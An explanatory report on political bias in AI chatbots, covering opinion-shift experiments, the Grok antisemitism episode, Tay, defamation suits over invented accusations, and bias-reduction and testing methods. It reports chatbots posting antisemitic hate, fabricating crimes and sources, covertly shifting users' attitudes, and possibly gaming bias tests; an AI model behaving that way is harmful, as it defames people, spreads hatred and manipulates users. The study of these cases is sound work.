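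Writing tools can have a similar influence. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. People whose writing assistant favoured one answer were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

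*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger Cornell University study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. People wrote about topics including the death penalty, fracking and voting rights, using an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was deliberately set up to favour one side. In a survey after the writing task, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position.

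Biased autocomplete suggestions shifted users' opinions by about 0.5 points on a five-point scale, according to a news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. The shift appeared even in people who did not accept the suggested text, so accepting it cannot fully explain the effect. Most users considered the suggestions reasonable. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the effect.

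That shift is about five times as large as the effect of GPT-4o's default summaries, but the assistants had a deliberate and consistent bias. A writing assistant with only a latent slant would probably have less influence.

### Can chatbots make people like their opponents more?

Most of these experiments measured opinions on issues. Experiments that measured how people feel about the other party were mainly designed to reduce dislike, and they did so briefly.

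*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* reports five experiments with 3,960 American partisans in all. In one, 500 people talked for ten minutes about environmental policy with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. Their warmth towards that party rose by an average of 4.3 points on the 100-point feeling thermometer.

That experiment had no comparison group, so any pleasant chat might have made people warmer. A later experiment tested this with 679 Democrats. Those who talked to a Republican bot then rated Republicans at 29.2 on average, compared with 17.0 for those who discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot and 17.1 for those who played a video game. Chatting with a polite machine therefore did not by itself cause the warmer ratings.

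Participants probably became warmer toward their opponents at least partly because their false beliefs were corrected. Democrats thought Republicans cared much less about green products than they really do. The Republican bot exaggerated this indifference too, but less than Democrats did, so it still made people's beliefs more accurate. Participants whose beliefs improved more also tended to become warmer. By the same mechanism, a bot more extreme than the user's own stereotype might increase dislike.

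In another experiment, the conversations also made participants more willing to talk to a real member of the other party. They could either do that or spend three minutes thinking about their own death. Of those who had chatted with a bot from the other party, 67 per cent chose to talk, compared with 61 per cent of those who had chatted about cats and dogs.

In the last experiment, 1,104 Democrats again felt warmer toward Republicans immediately after talking to a Republican bot (d = 0.46). A week later the effect had fallen to d = 0.05 and was not significant. The paper compares the immediate gain of 4.3 points to undoing eight years of growing animosity, but nearly all of that animosity would have returned a week later.

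### When the party and the opinion don't match

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each choose an issue they cared about and discuss it with a chatbot. The bot claimed to belong to the participant's own party or the other one and, independently of the party it claimed, either agreed or disagreed with the participant.

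The researchers compared each combination of the bot's party and whether it agreed with the participant against a bot from the participant's own party that agreed. A bot from the other party that agreed made people 4.27 points warmer towards that party. A bot from their own party that disagreed also narrowed the gap between their feelings about the two parties, but mainly by making them 2.28 points colder towards their own party. These feelings changed even though people's positions on the issue did not.

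At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again. The differences in warmth had disappeared.

Kim and colleagues used as their baseline a bot that shares the user's party and agrees with the user, which is the closest thing in this experiment to a sycophantic chatbot. Their main results therefore can't show whether talking to that bot made people colder towards the other party, because a rise in dislike in the baseline group would look the same as a fall in the others. They also measured warmth before the conversations, so comparing each group's warmth before and after could settle this.

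### Does default output make dislike worse?

Of these studies, the one by Potter and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a model's own slant affects feelings. Participants rated both candidates from 0 to 10. After conversations with models that favoured Biden, his average rating rose by 0.28 points, but Trump's also rose, by 0.12. The ratings of people who only wrote did not change significantly.

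On average, the models' slant did not make people colder towards the candidate it disfavoured. This may be because the models often mentioned good points about both men. Some Biden supporters may have come to dislike Trump more, which the averages would not show. The question was also about two famous politicians, not the people who vote for them.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) had people discuss policy with one of six models and then compared the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans. The gap between the parties hardly changed (+0.03, p = 0.71). But this is a gap in opinions, and the experiment by Kim and colleagues showed that feelings can change separately from opinions.

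Evidence from outside the laboratory points towards less hostility. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* compares millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Average toxicity fell by about the difference between a median comment and one in the mildest fifth. It fell even among comments probably written without AI help, so reading more civil comments may have made people more civil. However, a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes over the same period as the cause. People may also write more politely while still despising the other party.

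A good experiment would use Shu and colleagues' design with summaries of events in which the two parties opposed each other, such as a government shutdown. It would include a group that reads nothing and ask all participants to rate each party's voters on a feeling thermometer.

An experiment would also need to be large to detect a small increase in dislike. Ratings of the other party had a standard deviation of about 20 points in the contact experiments. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-point drop, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or about 6,300 for a one-point drop. They would need fewer if they also asked for ratings before the reading. The experiments so far could easily have missed a small increase in dislike even if they had looked for one.

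### Warnings and distrust

A warning that accuses a chatbot of favouring the other party weakens its influence, although warnings did not protect users of biased writing assistants. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation.

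Among participants who received no warning, agreement with the false belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Others first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28 per cent less. In this group, 22.1 per cent completely reversed their view, compared with 34.4 per cent of those who weren't warned.

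A milder message that models have some biases and developers try to correct them was significantly less effective than the partisan warning. This may explain why the warnings in the writing study failed. The partisan warning made people write longer replies and argue more, but a general statement that AI can be biased gives readers no particular reason to resist.

Most of the persuasive effect remained even after the strongest warning. The warning also made people less willing to accept accurate information, so it is a poor safeguard. Someone who has heard that a chatbot favors the other side may ignore its correct answer about how tariffs work.

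Some people conclude that a chatbot is biased without being warned. In the experiment by Potter and colleagues, Trump supporters who did not move towards Biden often complained of bias, and one wrote, "Your AI sounded like a democrat." Of the 312 Trump supporters, 15 became more supportive of Trump after the conversation. An obvious slant can therefore fail to persuade the people it is aimed at. It might also make them angrier at the party they think the chatbot favours, but the researchers did not report testing this.

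### How many people would it reach?

In a February 2026 survey, 51 per cent of American adults said they didn't use chatbots and 24 per cent said they used them every day (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026). The full report on the survey, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), found that about four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information but only 13 per cent used them to get news.

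Only a minority of people also seek election information from chatbots. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, in which 15 per cent planned to seek political information from chatbots. Many more were likely to see AI summaries at the top of Google's search results without looking for them. Use may be higher in Britain, where one in five adults reported using an AI chatbot or search service to find information about recent elections, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*.

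If the 3.9-point change in Biden's lead from the experiment by Potter and colleagues applied only to the 15 per cent of voters who planned to consult chatbots, the national margin would move by about 0.6 points, enough to decide a very close race. The true figure is probably much lower, because ordinary chatbots aren't required to volunteer opinions about candidates.

Repeated use could increase the effect. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), a press release about the history experiment, Karell says the effects are "modest but could compound" for frequent users. Whether they do depends on how quickly they fade. If a person reads a slanted summary every week, each one shifts their opinion by *s*, and a fraction *r* of any earlier shift is left a week later, the total eventually settles at

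s / (1 − r)

If each weekly summary shifted opinions by 0.1 points, as in the history experiment, and 90 per cent of the shift remained after a week, the total would eventually reach a full point on the five-point scale. If only 10 per cent remained, the total would level off at about 0.11 points, hardly more than after one summary. In the contact experiment with a one-week follow-up, about 11 per cent of the gain in warmth remained. Opinions about history may last longer than feelings after a chat, but Shu and colleagues did not measure them again.

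### When is a small shift a harm?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects reports of harm from AI. It distinguishes incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where it might. In *AI Chatbot Biases Influence Public Political Opinions*, the OECD lists the finding by Shu and colleagues as an incident because it considers the measured shifts in opinion an indirect harm to communities.

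The listing carries little authority, because an AI system wrote the explanation and the page has a disclaimer that its contents are not the OECD's official views. The reasoning is also too broad. If any change of opinion counts as harm, then so do the changes caused by a good history textbook. The only shifts in opinion anyone measured were in people who had agreed to take part in an experiment.

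The size of a shift in opinion doesn't show whether it was harmful either. GPT-4.1 moved people much further in the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison than GPT-4o's default summaries did in the history experiment. But it moved them towards the view of most economists, with arguments that were meant to be truthful, and few people would call that harm.

Whether the reader asked for partisan help matters more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles asked Claude for strategic advice on keeping a Republican out of the mayoral run-off, and Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. She had asked for partisan help and knew she was getting it. Someone who asks what happened in the 1919 Seattle general strike has less reason to be on guard, because they have not asked for help forming an opinion about strikes.

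*DeliberationBench* offers a way to judge influence without assuming that people's original opinions were right. It compares the effect of talking to a model with that of a deliberative poll, in which ordinary citizens study balanced material and discuss an issue. The two tended to change opinions in similar ways, including within each party. By this standard, a shift is more worrying if balanced discussion would not have produced it. The standard still depends on trusting the poll's organisers to choose balanced material.

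Even a shift that is trivial for each reader could matter if one widely used model moves millions of people in the same direction. Newspapers are slanted too, but in different directions, and readers often know a paper's slant. The risk of a mass shift is a good reason to monitor latent bias, but a weaker reason to call the history experiment an incident, because Aldahoul and colleagues found no such shift when models behaved naturally.

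Harm to political opponents would be easier to recognise than harm from a change of opinion about strikes. If a default summary made readers like a party's voters less without giving an accurate reason, those voters would lose the goodwill of people they had done nothing to offend.

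## What caused the public cases of hostile or false political output, and who answered for them?

The best-known case of hostile political output from a chatbot had at least three likely causes: hateful text in its training data, the users' posts it was answering, and instructions its developer had written. The false accusations chatbots have made about American conservatives look more like ordinary fabrication. The companies deny wanting any of this output, so their legal liability depends largely on what the law accepts in place of intent.

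### Sixteen hours of Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers people on his social network X. On Tuesday 8 July 2025, someone asked Grok to respond to a person who was apparently celebrating the deaths of white children in floods in Texas, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk's xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025). Grok named the person as Cindy Steinberg and remarked of the surname, "Every damn time." When users asked what this meant, it replied that people with such surnames, often Jewish, kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism", as CBS News reported. Another user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, and Grok chose Hitler.

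The accusation was also false. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what appears to be the same video to a TikTok post from 2021, four years before the floods. Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. Turkey blocked some access to the chatbot, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

Suspicion first fell on changes xAI had made to the system prompt over the previous weekend. xAI had added an instruction for Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. It had also added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, but it removed that one on the Tuesday.

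xAI itself blamed different instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its statement at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code around Grok accidentally brought back some old instructions. The company then ran "ablations", which means taking parts out to see whether the behaviour changes, and identified three lines as responsible:

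- Grok should speak bluntly and not fear offending "people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

xAI said these lines led Grok to prioritize matching the thread over its usual values, so it reinforced any hate speech already there. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

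The timing fits xAI's account, since 16 hours from 11 p.m. on Monday is 3 p.m. on Tuesday, and NPR reports that Grok's text replies stopped that afternoon. But xAI was investigating itself, and the weekend's instructions were also in force for part of that time. Outsiders would need the model and both sets of instructions to separate the effects of each set.

### Was the training text necessary?

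None of the three lines mentions Jews or asks for hatred of anyone. A model that had never seen antisemitic writing would be very unlikely to attach "every damn time" to a Jewish surname, and even less likely to explain the meme when asked. The posts in the thread could have supplied some of the words, and users suspected that Grok was drawing on far-right troll accounts, but it still had to recognise the kind of text they wrote. Grok therefore almost certainly needed hostile text in its training data to produce these replies.

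xAI's explanation mentions no change in training. If training did not change, the model could already produce such output, and the instructions led it to do so in public. A hostile thread already makes hostile replies more likely, and an instruction to match the thread's tone would strengthen that effect.

Before xAI gave its full explanation, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, doubted that a prompt could have such a large effect. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said he thought a change in training was more likely. He said he would try to prevent hateful replies in post-training, and compared relying on one system prompt to attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. Messing and xAI could both be partly right, since a few lines about tone could have this effect only if post-training had left the hostile behaviour easy to trigger.

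Grok could still write hostile text on request after the bad update. Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment* describes how, after the episode, a correspondent told Grok 4, the next version, to adopt that tone, and it warned readers to "be careful around Jews". Within days Grok no longer responded to the prompt in that way. Because the correspondent had asked for the hostility, the test doesn't show what the model would write without such a request.

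Grok's own posts also became a source of hostile text. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), Grok had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. On 15 July the company changed the prompt again, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of beliefs that earlier versions had stated.

### An accident or a choice?

Grok's remark about the surname was probably harm without intent, because neither the user nor xAI seems to have asked for hostility toward Jews. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were also unprompted. Other posts did involve intent, because neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust.

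xAI's part was less innocent than the word "bug" suggests. "Politically correct" is usually a label for people on the left, so the first of the three lines permitted Grok to offend one side in particular. Musk had also complained publicly when Grok stated that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, and he promised to change it. According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, he had asked for "divisive facts" to train it on.

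By July 2025, xAI also knew from experience that a small change of wording could have large effects. In May, Grok had repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI attributed to an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The evidence suggests that xAI chose to give Grok a political direction and a greater tolerance for offence, but not to have it praise Hitler. Someone at the company had written the old lines, although their return may have been an accident.

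The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested how well six chatbots detect antisemitism and other extremism. The results varied widely, with Claude first and Grok last, as Swindle reports in *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*. The ranking is only indirect evidence about what a chatbot will post, because detecting hatred is a different task from refraining from it.

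xAI apologised for the July posts, and the consequences for Grok did not end there. In February 2026 French police searched X's office in Paris, in an investigation that covers Holocaust denial by Grok along with sexualised deepfake images and the promotion of far-right content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026).

### Tay and its users

Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Messing thought this was partly true but didn't explain all the posts. The explanation fits an earlier chatbot better.

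Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Within 24 hours, users had baited it into making racist and antisemitic statements, including praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it down. Microsoft apologised for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Its research chief, Peter Lee, blamed a coordinated attack by some users, but he admitted a "critical oversight" and accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack (quoted in Durusau, 2016, *"Not Understanding" was Tay's Vulnerability?*).

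Microsoft already had a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users. Santa Clara University recounts that some press coverage called it the "nicer" or "kinder" of the two. The contrast suggests that users accounted for much of the difference. The comparison is loose, though, because the two bots worked in different languages and China restricts what people can post online.

Tay is a clearer case than Grok of a developer that did not want hostile output, but a weaker case of harm without intent, because the users who baited Tay wanted it to be hostile. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that Tay and Grok both seemed to take in live material from the internet, which adds to the risk. Either bot could therefore pick up hostile material that its developer had no chance to filter.

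### Crimes that never happened

The disputes over false accusations began when Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta because its chatbot had said he was at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise on "ideological and political bias" in its AI, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. The settlement did not determine whether the statement was defamatory.

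Starbuck then sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, seeking $15 million. His complaint lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025, and Judge Adams (2026) sets out each one in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Nine are accusations of sexual misconduct, and four place him at the Capitol riot. Most of the rest concern other crimes or abuse, including stalking a fictitious ex-wife and shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck also alleges that Google's tools invented sources. Google does not argue that any of the statements are true.

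PPC Land reported that Google first said the claims mostly concerned hallucinations, or fabrications, in its older chatbot Bard that it had addressed in 2023. That response does not cover the listed outputs from 2025. In court, Google argued that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case, so it can proceed to the exchange of evidence. She did not decide whether Google had defamed Starbuck.

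Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained about Gemma, a Google model that developers can download. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma invented an accusation dating from one of her election campaigns and got the year of the campaign wrong. Its links led to error pages and unrelated articles, according to her letter, which Android Authority quoted. Google replied that it had never meant Gemma for factual questions from consumers. It removed the model from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to developers.

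Blackburn found this inadequate. In a second letter, she pointed out that Google's main model, Gemini, did not invent a crime when asked the same question (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire*, 2025). She took this as proof that Google could prevent such output, and called the Gemma case part of a pattern of bias against conservatives.

### Bias against conservatives, or ordinary fabrication?

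Her first point is stronger than her second. Gemini's better answer is good evidence that this kind of fabrication is avoidable, at least for that question. But if Google had wanted to smear conservatives, it would be odd to smear her through a model for developers but not through its flagship product. A weaker model with less information about a person could produce a false accusation without any political cause when the question already contains the word "rape".

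Google's tools have allegedly made similar claims about people who are not known for their politics. James Keene, whose work as an undercover informant inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google, alleging that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he filed an amended complaint in October 2026, after a judge let part of the case proceed. The software may have confused Keene with the suspected serial killer he tries to get a confession from in the series. So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that a Munich court ruled against Google over AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams.

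Of the claims about Starbuck, the one about the Capitol riot is the most likely to reflect political bias. Chatbots often fill gaps with common associations, and news coverage associates the riot with Trump's supporters. A model that placed a conservative activist at the riot for that reason would be applying a political stereotype, even if its output was not generally hostile to conservatives. The nine claims of sexual misconduct have no such obvious link to his politics.

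Complaints alone cannot show whether a model is politically biased, because they come from people with the means and motive to complain. Suppose a model invented a crime in one of every 1,000 answers about any politician. A senator from either party who was the subject of 10,000 questions would receive about ten false accusations and might reasonably feel singled out.

To compare the parties fairly, researchers would ask the same model identical questions about many Democrats and Republicans, with web search off and then on, and count the invented accusations. They would need to match the politicians by how much has been written about them, since models tend to fabricate more about obscure people, and exclude accusations that someone really had made. If Republicans still received more false accusations, that would be evidence of unequal treatment. Researchers could also check whether the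 inventions followed party stereotypes, such as linking one party to riots and the other to a different offence.

Models' lower support for motions from conservative parties makes such a bias plausible. But voting against a proposal is very different from inventing a rape, so we can infer little about one from the other.

### What defamation law asks about intent

In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, it does not require ill will. Adams takes this standard from the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and adds two requirements from later cases. The proof must be clear and convincing, and it must concern the state of mind of the people responsible for the publication, not of the organisation as a whole.

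A developer could therefore be liable without any political motive if the people responsible knew that its chatbot was producing a particular falsehood and let it continue, but could escape liability for a chatbot hostile to a politician if none of them knew or suspected that its statements were false. This makes complaints important. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 outputs in his suit came after the second letter. Adams had not seen the letters, but held that they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who could act on them.

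Another part of Starbuck's case rests on much weaker evidence. He alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Claims Journal (2026) notes that the allegation of engineered bias came from the chatbot itself. A language model can produce an admission the same way it produces a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime, by writing what plausibly comes next. It would have no basis for either admission without access to design documents or usage records.

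Adams let both allegations stand because at this stage a Delaware court asks only whether a claim is possible and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour. She called the theory of deliberate engineering sensational, a word that Calvert (2026) repeats in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. Adams also noted that courts have treated invented sources as evidence of malice. That inference makes sense for a journalist, who knows when a source is made up, but a model can invent one without anyone at the company knowing.

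Evidence may change the result. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for the company in 2025 after both sides had gathered evidence. According to Adams, the court found that OpenAI had warned users about errors, and that the plaintiff had not shown that anyone at the company could have known the output would probably be false. Google made a similar argument about its own warnings, but Adams would not rely on them because their wording and placement were not yet in evidence. Google assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so her ruling does not settle whether it can be, either.

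People who are not public figures may find their case easier to prove, because under the Tennessee rule that Adams quotes, negligence in failing to find out the truth can be enough. A developer could then be liable for an accident that reasonable care would have prevented, which comes much closer to a remedy for harm without intent.

Defamation law offers little recourse against contempt for a group. One of the five elements Adams lists for Delaware is that the statement must refer to the plaintiff, and a remark that a party's voters are "sheep" refers to nobody in particular. The remark is also an insult, not a factual claim that could be proved false.

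### Discrimination without a purpose

American employment law can hold employers liable for some unintended harm to groups. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an electricity company had required a high-school diploma or certain test scores for jobs that did not need them, which disproportionately excluded Black workers. The Supreme Court held that this broke Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 even without a discriminatory purpose. Congress wrote this principle, known as disparate impact, into the statute in 1991. In a 2025 executive order, the president told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the order could not repeal the statute.

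Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not politics. If a private employer's screening model marked down everyone who had volunteered for the Republicans, that alone would not violate Title VII, whether or not the employer intended the result. A few places do protect political affiliation, including the District of Columbia under its Human Rights Act. Black Americans mostly vote for Democrats, so a model that penalised Democratic volunteers could reject more Black applicants, and that effect might be unlawful under federal law even though the model did not use race.

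Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include "political or any other opinion". But under Article 51, the Charter is addressed to EU institutions and to member states when they implement EU law. The EU's main directive on equal treatment at work, adopted in 2000, covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and does not mention political opinion. If a private firm's model rejected a job applicant because of their work for a political party, the applicant would therefore usually have to rely on national law, which varies between member states.

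## What reduces the bias, and at what cost?

Developers can try to reduce bias at every stage, from choosing the training text to editing the internals of a finished model. Every remedy has a drawback. Models trained on filtered text recognise abuse less well, instructions that work in a simple test can fail in a realistic one, and treating both sides identically can make answers less accurate. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on toxic language or on race and gender, so their effect on hostility between political parties is partly a guess.

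### Removing hostile text before training

Developers typically filter a collection by running a classifier over it and discarding the documents that score above a toxicity threshold. Companies publish few details about this filtering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "classification" among its filtering methods but doesn't describe what the classifiers remove.

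Even a good filter makes many mistakes when hostile text is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of documents are hostile, and a filter removes 90 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest. About 69 per cent of the documents it removes are harmless (1.98/2.88). Some of these would be news reports that quote abuse, or posts by people describing abuse they received. The filter also misses a tenth of the hostile documents, which would leave about six billion tokens of hostile text in a collection the size of Olmo 3's.

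A toxicity filter could also increase the data's leftward slant. The right-leaning sources in the OLMo 2 data were more extreme on the whole, so a filter aimed only at abuse might remove more right-leaning text than left-leaning text.

Filtering training data reduces hostile output, as Hu and colleagues found with partisan tweets. But *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on text filtered for toxicity were less likely to write toxic language and also worse at identifying it. Filtering for general quality, which developers do for other reasons, made models worse at identifying toxicity and *more* likely to produce it. A platform that wants a model to moderate political abuse therefore has reason to avoid one trained on heavily filtered text.

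### Can toxic text make a model easier to clean up?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that some toxic text in pretraining makes toxicity easier to remove later. Their argument depends on how a network stores concepts. It represents many of them as directions in a list of numbers, and because it has more concepts than numbers, the directions overlap. The researchers measure the "entanglement" of a concept P by its largest overlap with any other concept Q:

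E(P) = max |v_P · v_Q|

Here v_P and v_Q are the two directions, scaled to length 1. If the overlap between toxicity and a harmless concept is 0.8, subtracting one unit of toxicity also removes 0.8 units of the harmless concept. In a tiny test network, a concept overlapped less with others when the training data contained more examples of it. A model trained on little abusive text may therefore have a representation of abuse that overlaps with other concepts, which makes it hard to remove without damaging them.

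To test this in a language model, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Each version was trained on the same amount of clean web text, plus posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, which made up 0 to 25 per cent of the total. The posts came from the forum's "politically incorrect" board, so much of the abuse in them was probably political.

The models then continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a test set whose toxic prompts target 13 demographic groups, and an automatic tool scored the results for toxicity from 0 to 100. The researchers also tried several ways to reduce toxicity. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxicity direction as it writes, and preference training trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The loss in the table is the average prediction penalty on ordinary web text, so lower is better.

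| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

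The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10 per cent of the training data, and it rose again at higher shares. The models trained on 4chan also became steadily better at detecting toxic text.

Strong steering gave the 4chan model its lowest toxicity scores but raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which increased its perplexity from about 14 to 25. It is fairer to compare treatments that result in similar losses, such as medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model, which both gave a loss of just under 2.9. At that loss, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on a second set of prompts (14.28 against 13.33).

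The finding may not carry over to commercial models, which are far larger and train on hundreds of times more text. It also holds only if someone applies the treatment, because the untreated 4chan model produces more abuse than the clean one. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the cleanest training data gives the most civil chatbot.

### How developers test for even-handedness

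Developers work on political behaviour most directly in post-training. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further training could make a model less likely to write toxic text unprompted, but the model could still produce it in response to a prompt. It is more encouraging that a few good examples repaired emergent misalignment, but companies still need to test models with provocative questions as well as neutral ones.

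OpenAI's October 2025 test has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. On the border, for example, the neutral version is about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 1 on the five kinds of bias in OpenAI's definition, with lower scores meaning less bias.

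The two GPT-5 models in the test scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. Among those earlier models, o3 scored as high as 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107. Bias was slight on neutral questions, moderate on charged ones and strongest on charged liberal ones. It mostly took the form of personal opinions, one-sided coverage or language that escalated the user's own. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias.

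That last figure understates how often political answers are biased, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1 per cent of answers were political, a rate of 0.01 per cent overall would mean that 1 per cent of the political answers were biased. At that overall rate, a service that wrote a billion answers a day would produce 100,000 biased ones. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, still refers to the 2025 test and gives no new scores.

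Anthropic tests models for political bias with pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite sides, such as an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy and one in favour of the Republicans'. Its November 2025 test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused. The scores for even-handedness were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

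Anthropic reports that scores without a system prompt had risen further by September 2026, from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5 to 98.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1, while refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. The gain came from requests for persuasion and for humorous stories with a political point. Contempt is relatively likely to appear in humour, so this improvement is useful, although the test does not measure contempt.

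### What a company's own test can show

These tests are good evidence of whether a company's new model does better than its last one on the same questions, but weaker evidence of how companies compare. Anthropic used a system prompt to instruct its own models to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. This difference could explain some of GPT-5's lower score, and Anthropic acknowledges that such differences may affect the results.

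The company also decides what counts as bias. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the answers for even-handedness, its grades matched Claude's 92 per cent of the time, while human judges agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a difference in what the two models counted as even-handed. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one did what the user asked and the other only observed that the issue was complex. Claude failed such pairs. A user who wanted help with an argument and got only that observation would probably agree with Claude's grade.

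A good score may also reflect training for the test. OpenAI says it designed its evaluation to train models as well as test them, but a model could learn to score well on the five headings without becoming fairer at anything else. Neither test includes ranking job applicants or summarising a speech. A paired test compares two answers with each other, so a model that was equally rude about both parties could still score highly for even-handedness.

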